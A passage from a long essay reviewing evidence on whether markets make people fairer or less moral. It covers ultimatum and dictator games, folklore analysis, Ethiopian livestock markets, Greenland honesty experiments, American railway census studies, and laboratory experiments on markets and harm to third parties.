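People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers, but market integration did not make people punish more. In the statistical model, as a community grows from 50 people to 5,000, the most common response changes from accepting any offer to punishing any offer below half. Henrich and Henrich found in *Fairness Without Punishment* that most of the Yasawa villagers they tested would accept an offer of nothing. Henrich's explanation is that gossip can discourage bad behavior in a small village, since everyone hears who has behaved badly and can refuse to help them. In a large town the news does not reach everyone,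 so fairness depends more on people who are willing to punish offenders they have no connection with.

Adding a bystander who could punish the dictator usually made offers smaller. Henrich leaves the reason open, but the drop looks like the crowding out that Gneezy and Rustichini may have found in the Haifa day-care centres.

### Norms for dealing with strangers

Henrich explains the link between markets and fairness by the difficulty of trading with strangers. For most of human history, trading outside one's own group carried a serious risk of being cheated or attacked, so people traded with relatives, long-standing partners, or those whose rank made their behavior predictable. A community whose members come to share a rule of dealing fairly with outsiders can trade more and spend less on protection, so it tends to prosper. Other communities may then copy it, it may conquer or absorb them,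 or their leaders may adopt its rules because they see the advantage.

This resembles Bowles's model of how a trait spreads, except that the advantage can belong to whole communities as well as to individuals. Over generations people come to value the rule for itself and follow it even in an anonymous game. Where strangers seldom trade, people have less use for such a rule, and a player who keeps most of the money breaks no local norm. Henrich suggests that these players are putting their family and local network ahead of strangers.

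When Henrich was writing, the main rival explanation was that human generosity to strangers is a kind of mistake. On this view, instincts that evolved in small groups, where almost everyone was a relative or a long-term partner, now misfire in cities. The games are good evidence that this explanation is incomplete, because it makes it hard to explain why fairness varies so much between societies, or why people in the smallest communities give the least to anonymous partners and are the least willing to punish.

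These results are weaker evidence that markets in particular made the difference, because towns with markets also tend to have courts, schools and looser kinship ties. In the first project, the correlation between the market ranking and political complexity was 0.91, so the data could barely separate their effects.

### Objections and replies

In the first project, people who did more buying and selling mostly weren't fairer than their neighbours, as we might expect them to be if buying and selling made people fair. Henrich and colleagues found no link between wage work and ultimatum offers among the Tsimane, Aché, Au, Gnau, Machiguenga or Mapuche. The Orma were the exception, as those who had worked for wages offered more. Growing crops for sale was only marginally associated with higher offers among the Machiguenga, and made no difference among the Au and Gnau.

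Henrich answers that a norm belongs to a community. A child in a trading town learns the local rule about strangers whether or not they become a trader, so differences should appear between communities more than within them. The 2010 analysis therefore does not limit its comparisons to people in the same place. This reply is reasonable, but it means that most of the evidence comes from comparing a few societies that differ in many ways.

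It also does not address the Tsimane results. The first project ran games in five Tsimane villages at different distances from San Borja, the only town where villagers could buy manufactured goods or find paid work. Distance from the town predicted neither ultimatum offers nor contributions to a public good. Yet the villages did differ, and a player's village was the best predictor of their behavior. If market norms form at the community level, villages closer to the market should have been more likely to have them.

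Another objection is that players may not have seen the game as a deal with a stranger. Many seem to have compared it to something in their own lives. When the Orma heard the rules of the public goods game, they called it "the harambee game", after the collections their communities hold to build a school or a road. They contributed 58% on average, and wealthier Orma contributed more, as the rich are expected to do in a real harambee. In the ultimatum game, which did not remind them of a harambee, wealth made no difference.

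Other groups' behaviour also fits local customs. In Lamalera, a designated person cuts up each whale and distributes set portions to the crew, the sailmaker and others. The stake there was packs of cigarettes worth ten days' wages, and proposers may have felt that they were dividing a whale. The Aché and the Hadza both share meat and depend little on markets, but they behaved very differently in the game. Aché hunters often leave their kill outside camp for others to find, so as not to seem boastful, and the Aché offered about half. Some Hadza hunters wait until dark to sneak meat home without sharing it, and the Hadza made low offers and often refused them.

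Henrich and colleagues accept that some societies may produce people who are more fair-minded in general, while in others the game may bring to mind one particular custom. The Orma's contributions, for example, reflect their duties in a harambee, and may be a much poorer guide to how they would treat a stranger in another situation.

The most direct challenge came from the anthropologists Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace, who studied the Pahari Korwa of central India, a people who share a language and a culture but live in villages separated by forests and hills. According to Hazlitt's *The Imaginary Standard of Fairness*, Lamba and Mace invited 340 people in 21 villages to play the ultimatum game for a study published in 2013. Half was the most common offer overall, but The Dish's *What's Fair Is Fair* (2014) reports that some villages offered around 30% and others as much as 70%. Responders accepted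 all but five of the offers. Lamba and Mace argued that fairness may not be a cultural norm, or at least not one that a whole people shares. With only about eight proposers per village, chance would have spread the averages out somewhat, but the range is still as wide as the one the first project found across four continents.

They had made a similar argument in 2011, after an experiment in which people contributed to a shared pot. They found that 4% of the variation lay between villages and thought this similar to the 12% that lay between whole societies in the first project's ultimatum offers. They concluded that local ecology and demography caused the differences. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012) replied in *Culture does account for variation in game behavior* that 4% and 12% are not similar. In their own second-round data, differences between populations accounted for 10 to 24% of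 the variation in offers, depending on the game, while differences between communities within a population accounted for 3 to 4.5%. They added that a study of one people cannot show how much peoples differ from each other. They also rejected treating norms and local conditions as competing explanations, since people who share a norm can still act differently when their circumstances differ.

The reply holds up against the 2011 comparison, but it came before the ultimatum results, and other researchers have found much larger gaps within a single people. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* describes a game in which Agta foragers decided how much rice to keep. The average share kept ranged from 100% in the least generous of the 18 camps to 27% in the most generous. Differences between camps accounted for about 43% of the variation, and people shared more in camps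 with more stable membership.

Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill (2011), in *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, ran the dictator game in two neighbourhoods of Newcastle upon Tyne, England. Residents of the affluent neighbourhood gave away nearly half the money, while residents of the deprived one gave about a tenth. That gap is almost twice the range across Henrich's 15 populations. Dependence on markets can hardly explain it, because people in both neighbourhoods buy their food.

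The correlation between markets and fairness remains despite these findings, as it appeared in two rounds of experiments with mostly different peoples and different measures. But the findings suggest that poverty, or how long neighbours expect to stay together, can change behaviour towards others as much as markets do. To isolate the effect of markets, researchers need to compare people who share a culture and differ mainly in their access to trade.

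### Folklore from 943 societies

Enke studied many more societies, using their traditional stories instead of experiments. These stories are also relevant to whether old records could provide a baseline, because folklorists try to collect tales that modern life has not touched. If the values in those tales already vary with trade, then markets influenced the record long before AI existed.

In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) measured the importance of markets in 943 pre-industrial groups by the share of 30 concepts, such as "trade", "money" and "profit", that appeared anywhere in a group's folklore. He used the folklorist Yuri Berezkin's catalogue of 2,564 motifs, each a short summary of a story, image or lesson, which records the peoples who told them. Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Xue had already used software to detect which concepts each motif mentioned, directly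 or through closely related words.

He built four measures of morality in a similar way:

- Prosociality is the frequency of concepts such as sharing and helping, minus the frequency of concepts to do with selfishness.
- Trust is the share of trust-related concepts that appear.
- Moral universalism compares concepts such as justice, fairness and tolerance with concepts such as family, homeland and obedience.
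- Moral emotions are references to guilt, shame and anger.

Prosociality, trust, universalism and moral emotions were all higher where markets were more prominent. A group whose market score is one standard deviation above average, at about the 84th percentile, would typically be at about the 61st percentile for prosociality and the 66th or 67th for the other three. These differences are moderate, and many groups do not fit the pattern.

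A group with more recorded motifs has more chances to mention any given topic, so Enke controlled for the number of motifs. He also adjusted his margins of error because peoples with related languages are not independent cases. The pattern held when he compared only groups within the same modern country, and when he compared only neighbours less than 100 kilometres apart.

Because the market score and the moral scores come from the same stories, a people who liked stories about complicated social life could score high on all of them. Enke partly addresses this by building a similar score for education, from words such as "school" and "teacher". A higher education score was associated with more prosociality and less universalism, but had no significant link to trust or moral emotions. So it seems that not just any sign of a complex society would produce the market result.

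To test whether markets were the cause, Enke used two instrumental variables. One was how close a group lived to trade routes that existed before the years 600 and 1700. The other was how varied the natural environment was in the group's homeland, since he reasoned that people gain more from trade when their neighbours' land yields different products. Both predicted the importance of markets in folklore. When Enke used only the variation in markets that these two factors predicted, markets were still associated with higher scores on all four measures of morality, though the estimate for trust was too uncertain to provide much evidence when he compared groups within the same country.

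These estimates are harder to interpret than the simple correlations. For universalism, the estimated effect was more than three times as large as the ordinary estimate. If the instruments had only removed the influence of morality on trade, we would expect the effect to shrink. It could have grown because folklore is a crude measure of markets, which makes ordinary correlations look too weak, or because the instruments affected people's morals in ways other than through markets. Enke found that the two instruments produced statistically compatible estimates, but this would also happen if both had the same flaw. He calls the causal evidence tentative.

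His method also ignores context. A story in which a man shares his food and prospers counts the same as one in which he shares it and starves, because both mention sharing. A society may tell many stories about justice because its members practise it, or because they see so little of it. Folklore records what people thought worth repeating, while the games at least record what someone did with real money.

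Enke cannot say exactly how trade would have changed these values. People may have learned from experience that dealing with outsiders benefits them, and taught this to their children, or the values may have come from the courts and governments that often accompany markets. When he added a measure of how often legal and political institutions appear in the tales, markets still predicted all four moral measures. The institutions were associated with less universalism, so they are unlikely to explain the link between markets and universalism.

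## Neighbours with and without a market: Ethiopia, Greenland and the American railways

The fairness games compared peoples who differ in much more than how they trade. In the highlands of southern Ethiopia, people with the same ancestors, religion and way of life live at different distances from a market. The markets grew out of an emperor's army camps, so people's behaviour seems to have had little influence on who lives near one.

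### Markets that began as army camps

The Arsi, a branch of the Oromo people, had no towns or trading centres until the late nineteenth century, and traded animals within their own communities. Then Menelik, who became emperor of Ethiopia in 1889, conquered them and built camps to hold the area. Hundreds of soldiers moved into the camps with their families, and people began to trade there. After Menelik died in 1913 the camps lost their military purpose, but the trade carried on.

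In *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, Rustagi (2024) argues that this makes living near a market close to accidental. Menelik chose the sites because they were easy to defend. They were off the trade routes, had no part in the slave trade, and were too high for forest coffee. The Arsi had already settled their land by then, and custom forbade clans from taking each other's land.

Rustagi studied 52 settlement groups in the Bale Mountains, with about 26 households each. People there live mainly by herding and walk one to five hours to the nearest of three markets. Nobody has built roads since Menelik's time, so the walk takes about as long as it did a century ago. Most groups include several clans, so Rustagi could compare members of the same clan who go to the same market but live at different distances from it.

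The main measure comes from a public goods game that 720 people played in anonymous pairs. Each player had 6 birr, most of a day's wage, and could contribute to a shared pot, which Rustagi increased by half before splitting it between the two players.

Players made one choice without knowing what their partner would do. They also said how much they would contribute for each of the seven amounts their partner might give, from 0 to 6 birr. These answers avoid the problem Manski raised, because a player who says "if my partner gives four, I give four" doesn't have to guess what the partner will do. Rustagi uses the term "conditional cooperators" for people whose contributions reliably rise with their partner's. He also scored how closely each player's contributions followed the partner's. A player who always gives more when the partner gives more scores 1, and a player who gives the same amount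 whatever the partner gives scores 0. Nearly all the players who always gave the same amount gave nothing.

The other measures concern the forest, which each group manages jointly. Households take turns patrolling it against outsiders. Nobody checks the patrols, so a household that stays at home still benefits from its neighbours' work. Rustagi asked how many hours people spent patrolling, whether their group had a rule against grazing animals in the forest, and for how many months a year the rule applied.

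| Measure | Average | Change for each extra hour's walk from the market |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation score | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| Share of players who are conditional cooperators | 47% | −11 percentage points |
| Contribution without knowing the partner's | 2.05 birr | −0.54 birr |
| Contribution players expect from their partner | 2.67 birr | −0.59 birr |
| Time spent patrolling each month | 27.8 hours | −5.6 hours |
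| Share reporting a grazing rule | 45% | −17 percentage points |
| Length of the grazing ban each year | 1.5 months | −0.7 months |

These are large differences. If the relationship is linear, someone who lives four hours from the market spends about 17 fewer hours a month on patrol than someone who lives one hour away, and has a cooperation score 0.5 lower, a gap equal to the average score.

Four of the seven measures come from the same game and two from the same grazing rules, so they don't amount to seven separate confirmations. The forest measures also have another possible explanation. People sell firewood and charcoal at the markets, so a forest near one may need more guarding. Rustagi adjusts for how much forest each group had in the past, but that doesn't show how many outsiders are trying to cut it.

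Guarding a forest can't explain how people play the game, though. People who live far from a market expect less from their partners, but that isn't the only reason they contribute less, because they are also less willing to match a contribution when expectations play no part. The difference could still come from a local norm about matching what others give.

Rustagi also checked whether cooperative people had moved closer to the markets. He asked elders about the previous sixty years and found that households rarely moved from one group to another. Only 1.4% of household heads had left, for large cities. Groups near and far from markets were also similar in size, schooling, population density and how equally they shared land and cattle. The results barely changed when Rustagi took account of the distance to schools, mosques and government offices.

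A harder problem is that the camps brought people as well as trade, so the groups near them have had more than a century of contact with outsiders. Rustagi checked for outside influence by counting Arabic names, which were no more common near the markets. This is a weak check because the Arsi are mostly Muslim, and Arabic names probably reflect religious influence more than contact with soldiers and traders from elsewhere in Ethiopia.

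### Why a cow is different from a cooking pot

Rustagi thinks the type of goods matters. The people at these markets mostly trade livestock, and a sick cow can look healthy. The seller knows how much milk a cow gives and whether it has been ill, but the buyer can only guess. No vet inspects the animals, and going to the police over one or two cows isn't worth the trouble.

To find out how people deal with this, Rustagi told eight to ten people in each group a story. A man named Ibsaa sells his cows at a market to Barentu, whom he meets there, and some months later the cows die. Rustagi then asked what Barentu should do.

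Some people who lived near markets laughed at the idea of finding Ibsaa again. The market at Dodola draws about 5,000 people, lasts four hours and has no fixed stalls. People who lived far away seldom sold there because the trip takes all day and only 30 to 40% of visits end in a deal. They also worried that buyers would sense how badly they wanted to avoid walking the animals home, and would bargain harder. They sold to people they knew instead. Someone who cheats in those communities soon loses customers and may stop being invited to weddings and funerals.

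Rustagi concludes that people near markets need a rule about honesty towards someone they will never meet again, but people in distant communities have little need for one because reputation is enough to keep livestock sellers honest. The share of groups saying that markets teach people not to cheat fell by 36 percentage points for each extra hour's walk from a market.

The opposite happened in the invented example of Bowles's model, where honesty spread among people who traded repeatedly and declined among strangers who met once. Rustagi's explanation also doesn't show how the need for honest traders would produce them, since Ibsaa still makes more money by cheating if nobody can find him again.

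The Arsi's clans may fill part of this gap. When two Arsi strangers meet, they ask about each other's clan before they ask for names. A buyer who discovers the fraud soon enough can tell everyone the seller's clan, and people then avoid trading with that clan, so its members have a reason to keep each other honest. Strong kinship seems to help people deal fairly with strangers here, although researchers usually treat it as an obstacle.

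If hidden quality explains why markets affect cooperation, markets where buyers can easily judge the goods should have less effect. Rustagi tested this in two ways. The area has three other weekly markets that sell mostly metal pots, textiles and rubber boots. A buyer can see a dent in a pot or a crack in a boot. As with the livestock markets, people who live further away visit these markets less often and tend to be poorer. If prosperity or contact with the outside world made people cooperative, people who live closer to these markets should be more cooperative too.

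Living further from the other markets didn't lower conditional cooperation as expected. People who lived further away patrolled the forest about three hours a month more for each extra hour's walk, and their grazing bans were slightly longer. Rustagi has no explanation for this. Distance may also reflect something else about where a group lives, which is another reason to rely more on the game than on the forest measures.

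The second test used the livestock markets themselves, which run two days a week. People trade mostly animals on the first day and other goods on the second. Those who visited more often on the first day had higher cooperation scores and patrolled more. Visits on the second day had almost no link with cooperation and a slightly negative link with patrolling. Grazing rules, however, were about equally linked to visits on both days.

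Rustagi says that neither test is conclusive. Nobody knows how people chose the sites of the other markets, and cooperative people may choose to visit livestock markets more often. The goods sold on the second day also include honey and butter, which a dishonest seller could probably dilute without the buyer noticing. Still, both tests suggest that the effect of these markets depends on what people trade there.

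### Honesty in Greenland

The Ethiopian comparison is between places, while the Greenland one is between people in the same village, who differ sharply in how much they take part in the market economy. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023), in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, studied 543 people in 13 villages. Because they compared people within each village, differences between villages can't explain their results.

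Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022) describes the experiment. Players rolled a die in private and reported the result, with higher numbers earning them more. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but lying shows up in a group's average. Rolls of an ordinary die average 3.5, so if 100 players report an average of 4.5, some of them have almost certainly lied. In some versions, someone else, either from the player's own village or an outsider, benefited if the player reported a low number, so a lie that helped the player cost that person money.

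People who took part in the market economy were more honest towards anonymous others. Those who lived by traditional subsistence cheated less when the victim was from their own village, but not when the victim was an outsider. A summary from Lund University describes the result as moral universalism, since market participants distinguished less between their own community and outsiders.

Marginal Revolution's summary, that people exposed to markets are honest while traditional people cheat, is too blunt, because the traditional group did hold back from lying when a neighbour would have lost out. They had a rule against cheating, but it seems to have covered fewer people. Henrich had similarly suggested that players who made low offers in the fairness games were putting their own network first. The Greenland experiment comes closer to testing this idea because it varies who loses.

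It is less clear that markets caused the difference. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco report that the difference does not come from income and other socioeconomic differences, childhood background, kinship structure, cultural identity, links to the wider world, or exposure to religious and political institutions. But nobody assigned people to their livelihoods. Someone who follows rules when nobody is looking may find it easier to hold a job, and someone who feels strongly about the village may prefer to hunt and fish. Statistical controls can't rule this out if nobody measured the trait that matters.

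The results also fit poorly with Henrich's view that market norms belong to whole communities, because the Greenlanders who took part in the market behaved differently from their neighbours who lived by subsistence. The contrast between livelihoods may be sharper in Greenland than in the societies where Henrich and colleagues found no such difference. People may also learn from the work they do, as Kohn found with men who made their own decisions at work.

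### Railways in other people's counties

Neither of these studies follows people from before they had a market to afterwards. *Doux Commerce* (Posch and Raz, 2025) comes closer, using American census records from 1850 to 1920. Over that period, the country's railways grew from about 9,000 miles to 238,000, and its population from 23 million to 106 million. A farmer who had once sold to the nearest town could now sell to customers several states away.

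Posch and Raz (2024), in *Markets Make Humans WEIRDer*, an earlier draft of the study, explain how they calculated each county's market access. They used a formula from the economists Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck:

market access = sum, over all other counties, of (population ÷ shipping cost^8.22)

Here a shipping cost of 1.1 means transport adds 10% to the price of the goods. The large exponent makes the value of a market fall quickly as shipping gets more expensive.

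Suppose, using invented numbers, that a county can trade with a nearby town of 10,000 people at a cost of 1.1 and with a distant city of 100,000 at a cost of 1.5. The town adds about 4,600 to the county's market access and the city about 3,600, for a total of 8,100 after rounding. A new railway line near the city then cuts the cost of reaching it to 1.25. The city now adds about 16,000, so the county's market access rises to 20,500 even though no track was laid in the county.

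The distant line is useful to researchers because the effects of local railways are hard to interpret. A company might build a line through a county because its economy is growing or because its residents are eager to trade, and either could also change the residents' values. It is much less likely to build a line 300 miles away for those reasons. Posch and Raz therefore compared each county with others in the same state as their market access changed, and controlled for railways in or within 40 miles of the county. Most of the remaining variation in market access comes from changes further away.

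This doesn't remove every problem, because a railway line near a distant city may make it easier for people, newspapers and fashions, as well as goods, to reach the county.

#### What the censuses can measure

There are no fairness-game results from nineteenth-century Ohio, so Posch and Raz inferred people's values from old records, mainly children's names. If 3% of girls in a county have a certain name and 1% of girls elsewhere do, the name scores 75 on their index (100 × 3 / (3 + 1)). A name that is equally common everywhere scores 50. They treat a low score as a sign that parents identify more with the nation and less with their local community.

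They also measured how many married couples came from the same state or country. To measure how strict local norms were, they looked at how similar families were in size and in when they had children, and at how far a few denominations dominated local religion.

As a county's market access rose, words such as "buy", "sell" and "price" appeared on slightly more of its newspaper pages. This suggests that the formula for market access reflected a real change in local life.

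The table gives the 2024 draft's estimates of the effects of a rise in market access to about 2.7 times its earlier level, slightly more than in the invented example. The draft describes these as the effects of a 1% rise, but that doesn't fit its equation, which uses the logarithm of market access.

| Measure | Change | After taking account of nearby railways |
|---|---|---|
| Local names | Index falls by 0.93 points, or 0.14 standard deviations | Smaller, but still there |
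| Marriage within the same birthplace group | Falls slightly, but could be chance | No clear effect |
| Similarity of family life | Falls by 0.17 standard deviations | Somewhat smaller, but still clear |
| Religious concentration | Falls by 0.27 standard deviations | Somewhat smaller, but still clear |

The effects are modest, and it's debatable what they measure. Parents who choose a nationally popular name may identify with Americans in general, or they may have heard the name from a travelling salesman and liked it. Identifying with the nation also isn't moral universalism, since a nation still has outsiders. Religious variety is even less directly related to how someone would treat a stranger. The 2025 version adds tax records, election returns and patents, and reports that market access also increased trust and cooperation between strangers.

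#### Brothers and sisters named before and after a move

Posch and Raz also followed families who moved between states. They linked censuses to compare the names that the same parents gave to children born before and after the move. They then compared families who moved to a county with higher market access with families who moved to one with lower access. Comparing siblings removes the effect of anything about the parents that stays the same, such as how outward-looking they were to begin with.

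Before the move, names followed similar trends in both sets of families. For children born a year after the move, the index was already 2.45 points lower in families who had gone to a better-connected county than in those who had gone to a less connected one. For children born ten years after, the gap was 2.85 points.

Moving complicates this comparison because it changes which names count as local. A family still attached to its old home might pick names that were common there but rare in the new county, and the index would wrongly make the family look less attached to its community. Posch and Raz repeated the calculation, defining "local" by the old county throughout. The effect was smaller but still there, and this is probably the better estimate.

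The effect also depended on the father's job. It appeared in families where he worked in farming, manufacturing, transport, or wholesale or retail trade, but not where he worked in fields that mostly served local people, such as construction, entertainment or public administration. If living in a well-connected county were enough to change people, the effect should have appeared in those families too.

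This is good evidence that commerce itself mattered, though the second group's result is less certain because it had only about a tenth as many observations. Estate agents and theatre owners count as local even though they sell to strangers all day, so the split doesn't separate people who deal with strangers from people who don't.

Posch and Raz also looked at other explanations. Once they took account of nearby railways, market access had no clear link with immigration, incomes or the number of telegraph workers, but places with better market access did have more lawyers and judges. Including the number of lawyers and judges in the analysis barely changed the effects on culture, but the size of the legal profession is a crude measure of how well courts work. Bowles's idea that the rule of law makes it safe to trust strangers could therefore still help explain the American results. It fits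 the Ethiopian results poorly, because people near the markets there cooperated more even though they had almost no courts.

#### Less care from relatives

The 2025 version also reports a drawback. As market access rose, people relied less on support from their relatives. According to Slashdot's summary of the findings, *Do Markets Make Us Moral?* (2026), relatives became less likely to care for orphans, disabled people and the elderly at home.

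This could mean that people felt less duty towards their families. But railways also carried sons and daughters to jobs in other states, and someone in Chicago can't easily look after a mother in Kentucky, even if they want to. Some older people may have had enough money to live alone, or lived near an institution that would take them. Census records of who lived with whom can't separate these explanations.

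The reason may not have mattered much to the orphans. Posch and Raz think their results help reconcile the two sides of the old argument about commerce, because markets encouraged cooperation between strangers while weakening support within families. Enke's definition of universalism allows for both effects, since a person can treat friends and strangers more equally by giving strangers more, friends less, or both.

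### How quickly values change, and what kind of trade changes them

The American families began choosing different names within a year, but choosing a different name is easy, and newcomers may copy local fashions long before they feel any differently about strangers. The 2025 version reports that migrants also dealt more with people outside their own circle, which is better evidence of a change in how they lived. Rustagi cites an experiment in which trading financial assets also had a short-term effect on Israelis' trust.

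The Ethiopian results suggest that people learn much of this when they are young. Distance from the market made about as much difference among younger adults as among older ones. If people learned about honesty gradually through trading, the gap should be widest among the old, who had traded for decades longer. Rustagi takes the similar gaps as indirect evidence that parents pass their values on, as Bisin and Verdier describe.

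He draws the same conclusion from the fact that distance mattered about equally for men and women. But Arsi women usually move to their husband's community when they marry, often at a young age. A woman who grew up four hours from the market but now lives one hour away and behaves like her neighbours has probably changed since she moved. That would be more consistent with the evidence from the American migrants than with an explanation based on parents.

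A randomised trial could show more directly what adults learn. Rustagi suggests one in which new infrastructure makes it easier for some people to reach a market. If villages were chosen at random to get a road, the result would not depend on why an emperor chose a particular hill.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure more than the effect of trade. Villagers could also use the road to visit relatives, see a doctor or hear a preacher, and they might come home with more money. To isolate the effect of buying and selling, the researchers would have to compare people who used the road in different ways. Because villagers would choose how to use it, those groups might have differed from the start.

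Only Rustagi tested whether the type of goods traded makes a difference. Posch and Raz divided workers by industry, which separates long-distance commerce from local services but doesn't distinguish between types of goods, such as cows and cooking pots. The Greenland study compares people by how they make a living. The results of these last two studies could reflect the trust problem Rustagi describes, or something broader, such as getting used to depending on strangers.

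This difference affects how to read the fairness games. Henrich measured market integration by the share of food that people buy, which counts a packet of rice from a shop the same as a goat from a stranger. A shopper in Missouri can usually check the label, choose a familiar brand and ask for a refund, but an Arsi herder buying a cow can do none of these things. If Rustagi is right, people learn from markets to deal honestly with strangers mainly when cheating is easy, and they may learn very little from a market with good inspectors and a generous returns policy.

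## Do markets erode morals? The laboratory experiments

An Arsi herder who sells a sick cow harms the buyer, but many complaints about markets concern harm to someone outside the deal, such as a child working in a factory or an animal on a farm. A buyer and seller can treat each other fairly and still cause that harm. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) tested whether trading makes people more willing to harm a third party.

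### A mouse or ten euros

The instructions, quoted in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013), told participants that they were responsible for a healthy young mouse with about two years to live. A video showed them how mice die from gas. The choice was real, because the mice were left over from animal experiments and would otherwise have died. Falk and Szech bought and looked after the mice that participants saved.

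Some participants decided alone whether to take €10 and let the mouse die. Others were paired as a seller, who had the mouse, and a buyer, and they bargained over €20. If they agreed on a price, the seller got that amount, the buyer kept the rest and the mouse died. Without a deal, neither got any money and the mouse lived. A larger market had nine sellers and seven buyers.

Of those who decided alone, 45.9% took the €10. In the markets, 72.2% of sellers in pairs and 75.9% of people in the larger market were willing to accept €10 or less. The average price in the larger market was €5.10, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013). When Falk and Szech ran similar tests with ordinary consumer goods, markets made little difference, so markets did not simply make people sell everything for less.

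Luetge and Rusch objected in their letter *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets* (2013) that real markets have rules, and that the experiment didn't show which alternative to markets would do less damage. In a reply printed with the letter, Falk and Szech said that they were not questioning market economies as such, and offered three possible explanations for their result. Traders may see others trading and conclude that it is acceptable, they may share the guilt with a partner, or they may tell themselves that someone else will trade if they don't, which economists call the replacement logic.

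There is some evidence for shared guilt. Lifehacker Australia quotes the paper's finding that people who let a mouse die felt less guilty if they had done it in a two-person trade. The replacement logic probably explains little of the gap, because sellers in pairs had no competitors yet were almost as willing to trade as people in the larger market.

### Ten chances to say yes

The people who decided alone made one choice, but the traders played ten rounds. Falk and Szech classified each trader by the lowest price they would take in any round, so a seller who refused nine times and accepted €10 once counted as willing.

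This could create a gap even if markets had no effect. Someone with a 10% chance of giving in each time they face the choice would have a 65% chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds. Keswani and colleagues found that people do waver on moral questions.

*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2023) therefore added the two missing comparisons: a market that people played only once and a non-market choice that they repeated ten times. The victim was a leprosy patient in India instead of a mouse. Pairs of students in Zurich could split 20 Swiss francs, but then the experimenters would not donate 60 francs for a patient's surgery. In the market version, the two students bargained over the split, while in the non-market version, one student decided which splits to accept and the other had no say.

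The table shows the share of students willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds, using each person's lowest price | Ten rounds, using each person's median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Falk and Szech's comparison corresponds to 41.2% against 74.5%, close to their own result. The gap almost disappears when both sides have the same number of rounds, and the remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance.

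Repetition seemed to make people less moral, since more of them were willing even when judged by their median price. But the share who were willing didn't rise from round to round, so people weren't gradually becoming less moral as they repeated the choice. In the repeated non-market version, about 40% of students gave the same answer every time, and they were no more willing than students who chose once. The others switched between answers. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a good choice in one round may have made people feel entitled to a selfish one in another, though they didn't design the experiment to test this.

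The experiment had about 100 decision-makers in each group, so it could have missed a difference of roughly ten percentage points. Bartling and colleagues say they have not shown that markets never erode morals.

The low price of a mouse is also weaker evidence of moral erosion than it looks. A seller who would accept €3 might get €10 when bargaining alone with a buyer. If two such sellers compete for the same buyer, they may undercut each other until the price is close to €3, although neither cares any less about the mouse. Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2020) found in an experiment that prices can fall without any erosion of morals.

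### When someone else will trade anyway

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) argue in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* that these experiments may have underestimated the effect of markets. Each person could trade only once per round, so refusing to trade could often prevent some harm. In many real markets, a rival will make the sale instead. For example, if an airline cancels a flight to reduce emissions, its passengers may simply fly with a competitor.

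In an experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Five buyers and five sellers traded under different limits on how many units each could exchange, and a comparison group made repeated decisions alone. When each person could trade only one unit per round, the market eroded morals somewhat, even after the researchers controlled for repetition. When any one trader could supply or buy everything, people traded about as much as they would have if nobody cared about the vaccines. In that market, 83% of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing, compared with 16% in the market with one unit each.

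The result doesn't seem to come from a few unscrupulous people doing most of the trading. It was the same when Ziegler and colleagues grouped people with similar, middling scruples and told them so. People also traded more after learning that many others had traded in earlier sessions, which fits the replacement logic.

Ziegler and colleagues' finding of some erosion in the one-unit market seems to conflict with Bartling's result. One possible reason is that the non-market choice in Zurich also gave money to a second person, which could serve as an excuse for taking the money. In Ziegler and colleagues' comparison group, people weighed the donation only against money for themselves. If markets affect behavior partly by providing a partner who also gains, the Zurich comparison would have removed that part of the effect.

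Participants still mostly thought the trades were wrong, rating them about equally inappropriate in all the markets and only slightly less so than taking the money alone. The markets mainly changed whether people followed the norm. In an earlier draft, Ziegler and colleagues also report that people who had traded in markets with several units underestimated how much the other traders cared about the donations. Because of this pluralistic ignorance, a record of what people buy and sell could make their values look worse than they are, even to the people themselves.

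### Forty-five ways to test competition

A different victim, comparison group or trading rule can change the result, so one experiment may be weak evidence about markets in general. To measure how much the design matters, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of these designs with 18,123 participants, randomly assigned among them.

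In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, and those in the competitive group earned a bonus for beating someone else. The measure of morality was how much participants exaggerated their scores. In another design, people positioned sliders on a screen, sometimes competing for £10, and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

Huber and colleagues analysed all 45 designs in the same way and found that competition made behaviour slightly less moral on average, by 0.086 standard deviations. An average person in the competitive groups would be at about the 47th percentile in the groups without competition. Seven designs gave at least suggestive evidence that competition made behaviour less moral, two gave similar evidence that it made behaviour more moral, and the other 36 showed no clear effect.

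The true effect also varied between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. A new team that picked one of these designs at random could expect a result between −0.48 and +0.31. Ratings of the designs' quality didn't explain the differences, and neither did the type of moral behaviour or the way people competed.

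These experiments leave out much of what happens in a market, since competing for a bonus involves no buying or selling. In some of them, competition also raised the reward for cheating, so people who exaggerated more may have been just as scrupulous as before but more tempted. All the participants were online, competing with strangers. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat either the mouse experiment or the Zurich one as conclusive.

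### Tournament pay in richer and poorer countries

Who takes part might matter as much as the design. In 2009, Chen and Reinhart (*Markets and morality*, 2025) hired 180 online workers, mostly from the United States and India, to type out passages of Adam Smith in Tagalog, a language they didn't speak. Halfway through, they randomly assigned some workers to keep earning 10 cents a paragraph and the rest to compete in groups of three, where the most accurate typist earned 30 cents a paragraph and the others earned nothing.

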